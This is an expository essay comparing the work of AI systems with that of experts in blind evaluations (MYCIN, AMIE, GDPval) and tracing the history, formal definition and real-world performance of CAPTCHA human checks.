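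One friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The machine was given the same exchange but did not bring up the trip. An expert on a person has this kind of knowledge and an outsider lacks it, but the ban on personal questions kept the judges from using it deliberately. Outside an experiment, anyone who doubts a message from a friend can ask about something they did together. This would protect them less if an impostor had the friend's old messages, because a program might find the answer by searching them. In this experiment the program seldom used such facts, even when the archive contained them.

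## Experts asked which work is better

Someone choosing a doctor or an accountant wants to know whether the work is good. A blind expert comparison asks specialists which work is better rather than asking them to identify the machine. A program therefore gains nothing by making deliberate mistakes, and it can win even if its work is so good that judges in Feigenbaum's test would recognize it as a machine's.

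The organisers still hide who did the work, because knowing can change how people judge it. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with moral judgements that they believed came from a machine. A specialist might be just as harsh on a machine's diagnosis, or too kind to a respected colleague's. The organisers must also include work by human specialists as a baseline, because specialists reject a good deal of one another's work.

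### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN was an expert system, built at Stanford, that recommended drugs for serious infections. Its makers first evaluated it on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the evaluation was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. When they moved on to meningitis, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used a blind design.

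A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, and the researchers compiled a detailed summary of each. MYCIN chose drugs based on these summaries, as did five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a doctor in training and a medical student. The eight people could take as long as they liked and use any textbook. The researchers added the treatment the hospital had actually given, making ten prescriptions per case.

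Eight specialists from other institutions, who had published on meningitis, then wrote their own prescription for each case. They rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and in a standard format, and the judges did not know that a computer had written any of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
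|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Doctor in training | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, and the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the student's score could account for much of that. So the study supports the claim that, on ten cases, MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists. The student served the same purpose as ELIZA in the Turing tests, because the low score shows that the judges could recognise poor prescriptions.

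Even the best prescriber got only 65%, so the judges often disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had chosen the same treatment, but the other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Because the judges were evenly split, MYCIN failed to win a majority in that case.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism the laboratory later found. A doctor who prescribed every drug would do well on this test, even though it looks more objective than expert judgment. The county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable infection, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN never missed one either and was more selective, but only judges who know the harm unnecessary drugs can do would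 give it credit for that.

### Consultations with actors

Unlike MYCIN, which started from a summary that other people had prepared, AMIE, a medical system that Google built on a language model, has to question the patient itself. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played patients with set conditions, as they do in medical school examinations. Each actor had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with a primary care physician and one with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers told the doctors and the program not to reveal whether they were human.

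*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a larger panel of expert judges. Nineteen physicians and 20 actors in India and Canada took part in the study. The actors worked through each of 105 scenarios twice, once with a physician and once with AMIE, for a total of 210 consultations. Eighteen specialists in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine rated the consultations in their own fields, and three of them independently rated each consultation.

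The latest version, in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), moved from typing to speech and video. Its pilot study compared AMIE and physicians in all three forms. An automated grader, not specialists, gave these scores out of 100:

| Skill | Text: AMIE | Text: doctors | Audio: AMIE | Audio: doctors | Video: AMIE | Video: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
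| Taking the patient's history | 78.3 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| Observing and examining | 42.5 | 26.2 | 52.1 | 37.9 | 70.4 | 55.0 |
| Communicating and explaining | 95.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 72.5 |

AMIE scored higher throughout, but its lead in taking a history depended heavily on the medium. It led by 21 points when the doctors had to type and by less than one point when they could talk, because speaking raised the doctors' score by 20 points and did not raise AMIE's. Typed consultations probably made doctors look worse at this skill than they are, since few of them usually question patients by text message. The pilot was small, and the plausible ranges for many of the scores overlap. The doctors' range for communicating by video, for example, runs from 52.5 to 90.

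Typing also hides AMIE's voice, as the teleprinter did for Turing's machine. Letting doctors talk is fairer to them but makes the machine easier to recognise, as it was in the spoken Turing test.

### Forty-four occupations

OpenAI applied the method to many kinds of office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that people do largely on a computer, such as lawyer, nurse and film editor, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of work into 1,320 tasks. In one, shown on the conference poster of the same name, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to managing reservations.

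For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a model's finished work with the professional's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their choice. These tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and graders usually spent more than an hour on a comparison. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

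The usual headline figure is the *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which the graders thought the model's work was better than the professional's or just as good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the 2025 paper, 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", but 47.6% is just under half.

That result was soon out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

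OpenAI then switched to GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, whose scores appeared in the results table of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July 2026. GDPval-AA uses the same kind of tasks but mainly compares models with each other, and gives them Elo ratings like those of chess players. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten times as often as it loses. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first edition used an AI model as the judge, and the June 2026 edition set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and Claude Fable 5 had 1,760, so either would be expected to beat an expert's work about 99% of the time.

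A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 962 points in the July table, which implies that it beats an expert in about 45% of comparisons. But in April, OpenAI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3% of comparisons. Counting ties explains part of the difference, and changes in the judge and the software around the model could explain the rest. The "human level" of 1,000 points is therefore a rough guide.

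Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale again. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges and a scale on which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is set at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was first in the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points, a lead of 266 over the DeepSeek model, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. These scores cannot be compared directly with July's 1,000 points for human experts, so the newest figures are better for ranking models than for comparing them with people.

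### What a tie is worth

Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. The choice matters a great deal. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.2 gives enough detail to work out the wins, ties and losses separately:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins for the model | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
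| Clear wins for the professional | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Wins when graders may not declare a tie | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The same results for GPT-5.2 Thinking can therefore be accurately reported as 49.8%, 61% or 70.9%. The professionals also won or tied in 50.2% of those comparisons, since a tie counts for both sides.

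When ties count as successes, 50% is the wrong mark for parity, although the researchers' poster calls it the "parity line". Two equally good workers who tied 21.1% of the time would each win or tie in 60.6% of comparisons, and if a grader called every pair a tie, both would score 100%. GPT-5.2 Thinking is still well above 60.6%.

Ties also affect the apparent speed of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, but only 14 of those points came from clear wins. The other 18 came from ties, where graders thought the model's work was as good as the professional's.

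OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 gives only the combined share of wins and ties, 84.9%. If GPT-5.5 and the professionals were equally good, about 70% of the comparisons would have to be ties, but the highest share of ties in the table above is 21%. So GPT-5.5 almost certainly beat the professionals more often than it lost to them. The fairest single number counts half the ties as wins, and it comes within a point of the result when graders have to choose.

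### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Experts are the obvious judges of a prescription, but it is less clear who should judge a novel. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), whose title states its result, compared AI with skilled writers working in a literary style. No laboratory test can later show which passage was right, so the result depends on whose preference counts.

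A trained writer may notice a worn-out image or a rhythm that every paragraph repeats, while someone reading for pleasure may prefer a smooth passage to a strange one. Neither is wrong. Ordinary readers are the right judges of whether a publisher could sell the machine's book. Trained writers are better judges of whether the machine has mastered the craft, though they may also favour whatever their own teachers admired.

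Combining the votes of experts and ordinary readers can hide a disagreement between them. In an invented example, 40 writers and 120 ordinary readers each choose between a machine's passage and a person's. If 20% of the writers and 60% of the readers prefer the machine's, it gets 8 votes from the writers and 72 from the readers, half of the 160. From the combined result, it would seem that nobody could tell which passage was better, although the two groups had clear and opposite preferences. Strangers and friends split in a similar way in the *Individual Turing Test*.

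An organiser should therefore publish the two groups' verdicts separately. Occupational experts can also respond to appearance. In GDPval, graders liked Claude Opus 4.1's layout and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's overall win-or-tie rate was nearly nine percentage points higher than GPT-5's. That preference may be right for a sales presentation, but a client would probably care more about correct calculations in a set of accounts.

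### What an average can hide

Two GDPval graders looking at the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work really is better, and that each grader independently recognises it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 71% when *p* is about 82%. Under these assumptions, a machine whose work was always better would still win only about 82% of its comparisons. It could win more in practice, because graders probably agree more when the gap in quality is wide. But disagreement still pulls every score towards 50%, so a score can understate how good or bad a machine is.

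Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to judge comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and these experts preferred GPT-5's work 23% of the time.

Style can also reveal that a machine made the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but not from the contents, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Yu and colleagues could avoid this problem by putting every prescription into one format, since reformatting a drug and a dose loses nothing. That would not work for a slide deck, because its appearance is part of the work being judged. Researchers could instead ask graders, after each verdict, which piece they think a machine made, and check whether correct guesses go with lower or higher ratings.

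A more serious weakness is that a win rate counts every loss equally. Experts also rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic". That last category includes a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 1.8% of all its work, or one piece in 55, was rated catastrophic.

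Whether that is tolerable depends on the cost of a catastrophe. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on one of these tasks costs $361 on average. If one task in 55 ends in a catastrophe, and each catastrophe costs about $20,000 on average, the losses come to more than $361 per task, so a firm that used GPT-5's work unchecked would lose more than it could save. In medicine or law a single mistake can easily cost that much. The calculation is too generous to professionals because it assumes they never make such mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues did not have anyone rate the professionals' losing work for severity, so their study has no human baseline for catastrophes.

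GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones lose much less often. But as catastrophic errors become rarer, a test of this size is less likely to find them. If a model makes one catastrophic error in every 500 tasks, there is a 64% chance that a test of 220 tasks will contain none. A hospital that handles thousands of patients a year will then encounter the error before researchers do.

### A proof that would give the machine away

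In fields where an answer can be proved right, a machine can now do better than the experts, which makes the machine easy to spot. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-5.5 had helped to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest size at which a network must contain a certain kind of order. Among any six people, for example, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The proof concerns "off-diagonal" Ramsey numbers, for which the two groups differ in size, and shows how these numbers behave as the groups grow. Lean, a computer program that checks proofs step by step, later verified it.

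A mathematician who ran Feigenbaum's test just before the announcement could have identified the computer by asking both players to prove this fact, since the human specialist would have had no such proof. If the mathematician had instead been asked whose answer was better, the computer would have won, and because of Lean, the verdict would not have depended on the mathematician's taste.

One proof is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. The company also chose which success to announce, and the model worked inside special software and only "helped" to find the proof. However, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, reports two further results on the gaps between prime numbers and a score of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It reports no GDPval results.

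### From a finished task to a job

A good score in a blind expert comparison supports the claim that, on tasks like those tested, people would usually do as well with the machine's finished work as with a professional's. GDPval now supports this for a wide range of office tasks, as the 1979 study did for prescribing in ten cases of meningitis. This claim is more useful than "judges could not tell which was which" because it does not depend on whether the machine sounds human.

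Expert comparisons test tasks rather than whole occupations. Every GDPval task comes with a clear request and the necessary files, and somebody has already decided that it needs doing. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, confidential information, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When the instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Models also won less often on tasks that take people longer. AMIE has to find out more for itself, but its patients are actors following a scenario, and none of them return a week later because the treatment failed. Nilsson's employment test and the economic test would cover these parts of a job.

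Someone must also be responsible for the result. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be valuable to doctors with little experience of a disease, but left open the legal implications of using it and whether doctors would accept it. Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of the problem and found that an expert needs 109 minutes on average to check a model's work.

GPT-5 could produce work about 90 times faster than a professional, but the time saved is much smaller if a professional checks each piece and redoes the task from the beginning whenever GPT-5's work falls short, which happens about 61% of the time. The average task then takes 4 minutes for the model, 109 for checking and 246 for redoing failed work. The total is about 360 minutes instead of 404, or only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, and assuming the other times stay the same, the total would fall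 to about 175 minutes. The professional would then spend most of their working time checking the model's work.

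## Human checks: how CAPTCHAs are defined and why they were expected to work

The specialists who graded office work for OpenAI usually spent more than an hour on each comparison. A website that offers free email accounts has to decide in seconds whether a new visitor is a person, perhaps thousands of times a day. Only a program can work at that speed, so the designers of human checks needed puzzles that a program can set and mark but cannot solve.

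### Programs that signed up in bulk

Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file to ask visiting programs to stay away from certain pages. In *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, Baird and Popat (2002) write that human checks were needed partly because some programs deliberately ignored these requests.

The search engine AltaVista had this kind of trouble in 1997. It let anyone submit the address of a page it had missed, and ranked pages partly by how many others linked to them. Robinson (2002), in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, reports that some site owners created thousands of pages linking to their own site and wrote programs to submit them all.

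Online polls had the same weakness. In November 1999 the news site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and it recorded voters' internet addresses to prevent people from voting twice. According to *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote programs that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

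By September 2000, companies were sending programs into Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise products or collect personal information. Spammers were using other programs to open hundreds of free email accounts at a time. Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, described the problem to computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and asked for a way to keep the programs out.

### From Naor's proposal to the distorted word

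The cryptographer Moni Naor, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed that a web service should set each user a problem before handling a request. The problem should be easy for people, but the best known programs should fail on a "non-negligible fraction" of its instances. He also wanted to use such problems against junk mail. Von Ahn and colleagues date the unpublished manuscript to 1997, while Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, gives 1996.

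Yampolskiy lists the properties Naor wanted the puzzles to have. A program must be able to produce many puzzles together with their answers. People must be able to solve them quickly and with few mistakes, by picking from a menu or typing a few characters. Programs must often fail to solve them, even when the programs' makers know exactly how the puzzles are generated. Each puzzle must also take up little of the screen.

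Naor did not design a working test, but Andrei Broder and his colleagues built one for AltaVista in 1997. Their software picked random letters, set each in a random typeface, and rotated and resized them, so the result looked like a ransom note. People could read it, but the text-recognition software of the time could not. Broder told Baird and Popat that the test had cut spam submissions by more than 95%.

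At Carnegie Mellon, Manuel Blum, his student Luis von Ahn and John Langford answered Manber's request in 2000 without knowing about AltaVista's check. They named their idea CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". They formally defined it in 2003, in the paper they wrote with Nicholas Hopper.

Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA, showed seven distorted and overlapping words from an 850-word dictionary and asked the user to type any three. Udi Manber of Yahoo feared that this would put off real customers, so the company used a version with a single word on a cluttered background, which was easier for both people and programs.

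### Pictures and sounds

Text became the most common material for CAPTCHAs. One reason, according to Baird and Popat, is that a distorted word has one correct answer, which everyone types the same way. Someone looking at a picture of a dog might type "dog", "puppy" or "spaniel".

The Carnegie Mellon group tried pictures anyway. In their puzzle Pix, the user saw several pictures of the same thing, taken from a large collection of labelled images, and had to name it. One version, Animal-Pix, avoided the spelling problem by offering twenty animals to choose from, but a program could then guess correctly 5% of the time. In another puzzle, Bongo, the user saw two groups of patterned blocks and had to sort four more blocks into the right groups. Harry Foundalis, a researcher at Indiana University, had spent years on a program for the kind of pattern puzzle Bongo was based on, and by 2002 it could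 solve Bongo's puzzles quickly.

Audio puzzles serve people who cannot see the screen. One, Byan, first played English words over words in other languages. After somebody found a way to solve it, the designers distorted the tones of the English words as well.

CAPTCHAs based on images or sound shut out anyone who can neither see nor hear well. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore hoped for a puzzle based on understanding a passage of text, but programs in 2003 were about as bad at writing sensible passages as at recognising them, so a computer could not produce the puzzles. Today's language models can do both, so computers could now produce such puzzles but could also solve them.

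### The definition of 2003

Formally, a test is a program *V* that questions a person or another program and always ends by accepting or rejecting them. The test-taker's *success* is the probability that *V* accepts them.

The first requirement is that people can pass the test, which is called *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a share α of people each pass with probability greater than β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.95, for example, at least nine people in ten must each pass more than 95% of the time. Designers can establish this only by trying the test on people, and the result depends on whom they choose. A colour puzzle might work well for most people but very badly for those who are colour-blind.

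The requirement for programs is harder to state, because nobody can prove that no program will ever pass. Von Ahn and colleagues regard the human brain as a program that does pass. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. The designer of a code assumes that some mathematical task, such as factoring a very large number, is infeasible, and then proves that anyone who broke the code could also do that task. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical task with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence.

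They call such a problem *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program can solve at least a share δ of its instances within time τ, and researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. An *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* is then a test that meets two conditions:

1. At least a share α of people pass with a probability greater than β.
2. Anyone who had a program that passed with a probability greater than η could use it to solve a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

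As long as the AI problem remains unsolved, no program can pass more often than η, so the check is useful if η is far below β.

The puzzle Matcha shows how a proof of the second condition works. It displays two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. A wrong answer fails. A correct "yes" passes, and a correct "no" leads to another pair. The hard problem is to work out which of, say, 1,000 equally likely originals a distorted picture came from. Suppose that someone has a program that passes Matcha 99% of the time. They can use it to compare the distorted picture with every original in turn, then choose at random among those it calls a match. The proof guarantees that they will be right at least this often:

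0.99 ÷ (1 + 2 × 1,000 × 0.01) = 0.99 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.7%

This is because the program may wrongly match up to 2% of the originals, or about 20, and the right one is hidden among them. The guarantee is still better than a blind guess, which would be right only 0.1% of the time. For a program that passes Matcha half the time, the guarantee drops below blind guessing, as it should, because a program that always answers "yes" passes half the time without looking at the pictures.

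Yampolskiy remarks that "hard" in this definition depends on a vote among researchers. Blum expected computers to solve all of these problems eventually. This matters less for a human check than for a code, which may have to protect a message for decades. A human check only has to work when somebody takes it, because programs written later cannot change the result.

The P in CAPTCHA stands for "public", meaning that attackers may know everything about the test except the random choices it makes for each visitor. Von Ahn and colleagues exclude, for example, a test that takes its questions from a secret book, because someone who stole the book would pass without any advance in artificial intelligence.

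### What repetition costs

If the best program passes a check 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row reduces its chance to 1%. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs until people almost always pass and programs almost never do. The designer chooses how many rounds to use and how many mistakes to allow.

Suppose a person solves each puzzle 95% of the time and a program 20% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that each round takes 13 seconds, the average time that von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues measured in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) for a check with two distorted words.

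| Rule | A person passes | A program passes | A person's time if they do every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 95% | 20% | 13 seconds |
| 2 rounds, both right | 90.3% | 4% | 26 seconds |
| 6 rounds, all right | 73.5% | 0.006% | 78 seconds |
| 5 rounds, at least 4 right | 97.7% | 0.7% | 65 seconds |
| 10 rounds, at least 8 right | 98.8% | 0.008% | 130 seconds |

Requiring a perfect score keeps programs out, but it also rejects honest users who make one mistake in six rounds. Allowing a few mistakes lets those users pass but makes the test longer. By a common convention, a program should pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts, partly because a spammer who has to download 10,000 puzzles for each success is easy to notice. With these invented rates, the shortest test that meets this limit and still admits 95% of people has ten rounds. That would take two minutes, and few people would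 spend that long on puzzles to open an email account.

As programs improve, the number of puzzles needed rises steeply. In the general formula, it grows with the inverse square of the gap between β and η, so halving the gap can quadruple it.

Repeating the puzzle also does not help people who cannot do it, such as a blind person asked to read ten distorted words. Repetition raises the pass rate among the share α of people who can do the puzzle, but leaves α unchanged.

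### Either the check holds or somebody solves a hard problem

Von Ahn and colleagues call a CAPTCHA a "win-win situation". If no program can pass it, websites can use it to keep programs out. If a program does pass, its author, who may be a spammer, has solved a useful problem in artificial intelligence. One use they describe for such a program is hiding messages in pictures. The sender encodes each part of the message in the choice of picture, and the receiver's program can still recognise the pictures after a censor has distorted them.

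The first serious attacks were a fair test of the argument. In the spring of 2002, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision specialist at Berkeley, told Robinson that writing a separate program for each puzzle was probably feasible but a waste of time, since a simple change to the puzzle would defeat the program. That September, Malik and his student Greg Mori solved most instances of Yahoo's puzzle, using a technique Malik had helped develop for finding known objects in cluttered scenes by comparing shapes. Robinson (2002) reports in *Up to the Challenge* that Blum was delighted, particularly because the method was so general.

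Researchers had learned much less from an earlier attack. Henry Baird and Monica Chew adapted a program for reading printed text, and the adapted program could solve some of Yahoo's puzzles. It always solved the same ones, so Yahoo could have stopped it by no longer using those puzzles.

Later attackers also mostly built narrow programs. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) describes training a neural network on the distorted letters of one website's check. The method worked well on checks from Yahoo, Google, Ticketmaster and two other companies, but each type of check needed its own network.

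Chellapilla and colleagues also compared how well their networks and 44 employees of a software company read single distorted letters and digits. People read the characters well under mild rippling but badly at the two strongest settings, while the network still got more than 96% right at the strongest. The networks did at least as well as people under all common kinds of distortion. The difficulty of finding where one letter ends and the next begins still protected these checks. These narrow programs therefore produced a useful finding, though mainly for designers of the next check.

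The formal definition allows such narrow solutions. For a distorted-word check, the "hard AI problem" is reading a particular set of words under a particular set of distortions. A network that can do this has solved the problem as defined, even if it fails on a new typeface. The win-win claim is therefore true by definition for some puzzles, but breaking one may advance AI very little. Von Ahn and colleagues recognised this risk and urged attackers to look for solutions that generalise.

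A program may also be able to solve a puzzle without having the ability the puzzle is meant to test. Pix appears to require recognising objects, but its picture collection is public, so a program could look up each picture and copy the label. The designers therefore distorted the pictures, but a program still only has to match each distorted picture with its original, which does not require recognising the object. Malik thought a much harder puzzle would show very different pictures with one idea in common, such as a photograph of a woman, a Picasso-style painting, and an evening gown and shoes left on the floor.

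The argument leaves out an outcome that occurred in practice. After Yahoo introduced its check, abuse of its accounts kept increasing, and Manber told Robinson that some companies seemed to be employing people to solve the puzzles for hours a day. The spam continued even though no program had passed and nobody had solved an AI problem. The check had correctly identified its visitors as human, but Manber thought the real problem was to recognise that many accounts belonged to the same person.

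The check could still help by making spammers spend more time or wages on each account, as Chellapilla and colleagues describe. A site can add to this by setting further puzzles before it lets an account send more messages. This justifies human checks better than the win-win argument does, because it holds even if dishonest people solve the puzzles.

Even when an attack on a CAPTCHA advances research, it harms the website that relies on the test. As an academic, Manber was pleased by Malik and Mori's success, but he added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

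### Making the answers useful

The second half of the bargain is most convincing when solving the puzzle does work that somebody wants done. Luis von Ahn and another group of colleagues built reCAPTCHA on this idea. They estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, spending hundreds of thousands of hours on them. Libraries and companies were scanning old books at the time, and text-reading software failed to read the faded print about a fifth of the time.

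reCAPTCHA had two text-reading programs process each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in the dictionary, the system showed it to website visitors. It could not mark their answers, because it did not know the word either. It therefore displayed a second word that it did know, without saying which was which. A visitor who typed the known word correctly passed, and the system counted their reading of the other word as a vote.

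Each person's reading counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people who agreed with each other and with one program were therefore enough. If the first three people agreed with each other but with neither program, the system accepted their reading and began using the word as a known word to test other visitors. The test words were therefore words that both programs had misread.

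In its first year, reCAPTCHA transcribed more than 440 million words, about the number of difficult words in 17,600 books. On a sample of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, it was 99.1% accurate, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-reading program. It made 216 mistakes, and two professional typists working on the same articles made 189 before corrections.

The win-win argument is much stronger here than it was for invented distortions. The known words made up about 4% of the words in the scanned books, so a program that could read half of the puzzles could immediately improve the transcription of such books by about two percentage points. But each visitor's answer also provided a labelled example of a word that programs could not yet read, which is what someone would need to train a better program.

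reCAPTCHA does not strictly meet the 2003 definition. The guarantee against programs holds only if attackers have not obtained the system's list of known words and their answers, so it depends on a secret database, which von Ahn and Blum had earlier ruled out. Real scanned words come with this difficulty, because a computer cannot generate an endless supply of them along with the answers.

### Two kinds of mistake

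Like a two-party Turing test, a human check can wrongly reject a person or accept a program, but the acceptable error rates are very different. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment recognised real people as human 67% of the time. That is a respectable baseline for a conversation, but a shop could not stay in business if its check turned away a third of its customers.

The difference is even larger for programs. A chatbot that fooled 5% of its judges would fail any Turing test, but von Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program passes it 5% of the time. The threshold is this low because a spammer's program can keep trying all day, whereas each judge sees a chatbot only once.

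Judges in a Turing test also usually know that about half of the witnesses are machines, but a website may receive far more attempts from programs than from people. Suppose a check passes 96% of people and 1% of programs, and in one day 1,000 people apply for accounts while programs make 100,000 attempts. The site will create 960 accounts for people and 1,000 for programs, so programs will get most of the new accounts even though the check stopped 99% of their attempts. If programs passed only once in 10,000 attempts, they would get ten accounts.

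A very low pass rate for programs also lets a site give people a second chance. Visitors passed reCAPTCHA 96.1% of the time overall, and those who failed and tried again within 30 seconds passed 89.9% of the time. If everyone who failed tried once more, about 99.6% would get in, while a program's chance would only double, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. The lower pass rate on the second attempt suggests that some failures come from visitors who find the puzzle hard every time, not from typing mistakes. These visitors will make up much of the 0.4% still locked out.

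## How human checks perform in use, and what is replacing puzzles

A CAPTCHA works only while people can solve its puzzles more easily than programs can. Distorted text no longer met that condition by 2014. That year, researchers at Google, which had bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, reported a program that read reCAPTCHA's hardest text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Google then began asking most visitors only to tick a box saying "I'm not a robot", and kept picture puzzles for those it still suspected of being programs. Programs have since caught up with people on many picture puzzles too.

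### People and programs on the same kinds of puzzle

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) measured how people perform on the puzzles that websites use. The researchers inspected 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68, sliders on 14, distorted text on 14 and small games on nine. They then paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten puzzles each. They took the programs' scores from the fastest published attack on each type of puzzle.

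| Type of check | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Choosing pictures (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choosing pictures (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Moving a slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | not known | 5.3 | 96% |

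Programs were more accurate than people wherever accuracy figures exist for both. But the published attacks used different puzzles from the ones the participants solved, and researchers who publish an attack choose a version of the puzzle on which it works.

Some of the human figures also understate people's ability. The 71% to 85% for the box appears to be the share of participants whom Google let through on the click alone, so it measures Google's trust in them. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues counted how often people who saw the same puzzle typed the same answer. Average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization. It reached 93% on the simplest puzzles, still well below 99.8%.

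Half of the participants thought they were testing account-creation forms. On average, they took 27% longer to solve the puzzles than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, so laboratory timings probably understate how long the puzzles take in real use. Older people were slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, or some 4.5 seconds between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old.

Solving rates leave out people who give up. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started did not finish. They faced ten puzzles in a row for small pay, so a shop would probably not lose 30% of its customers over one puzzle. Still, if 30 people in 100 give up and 85% of the rest succeed, the puzzle lets in only about 60 of the 100, even though its solving rate is 85%.

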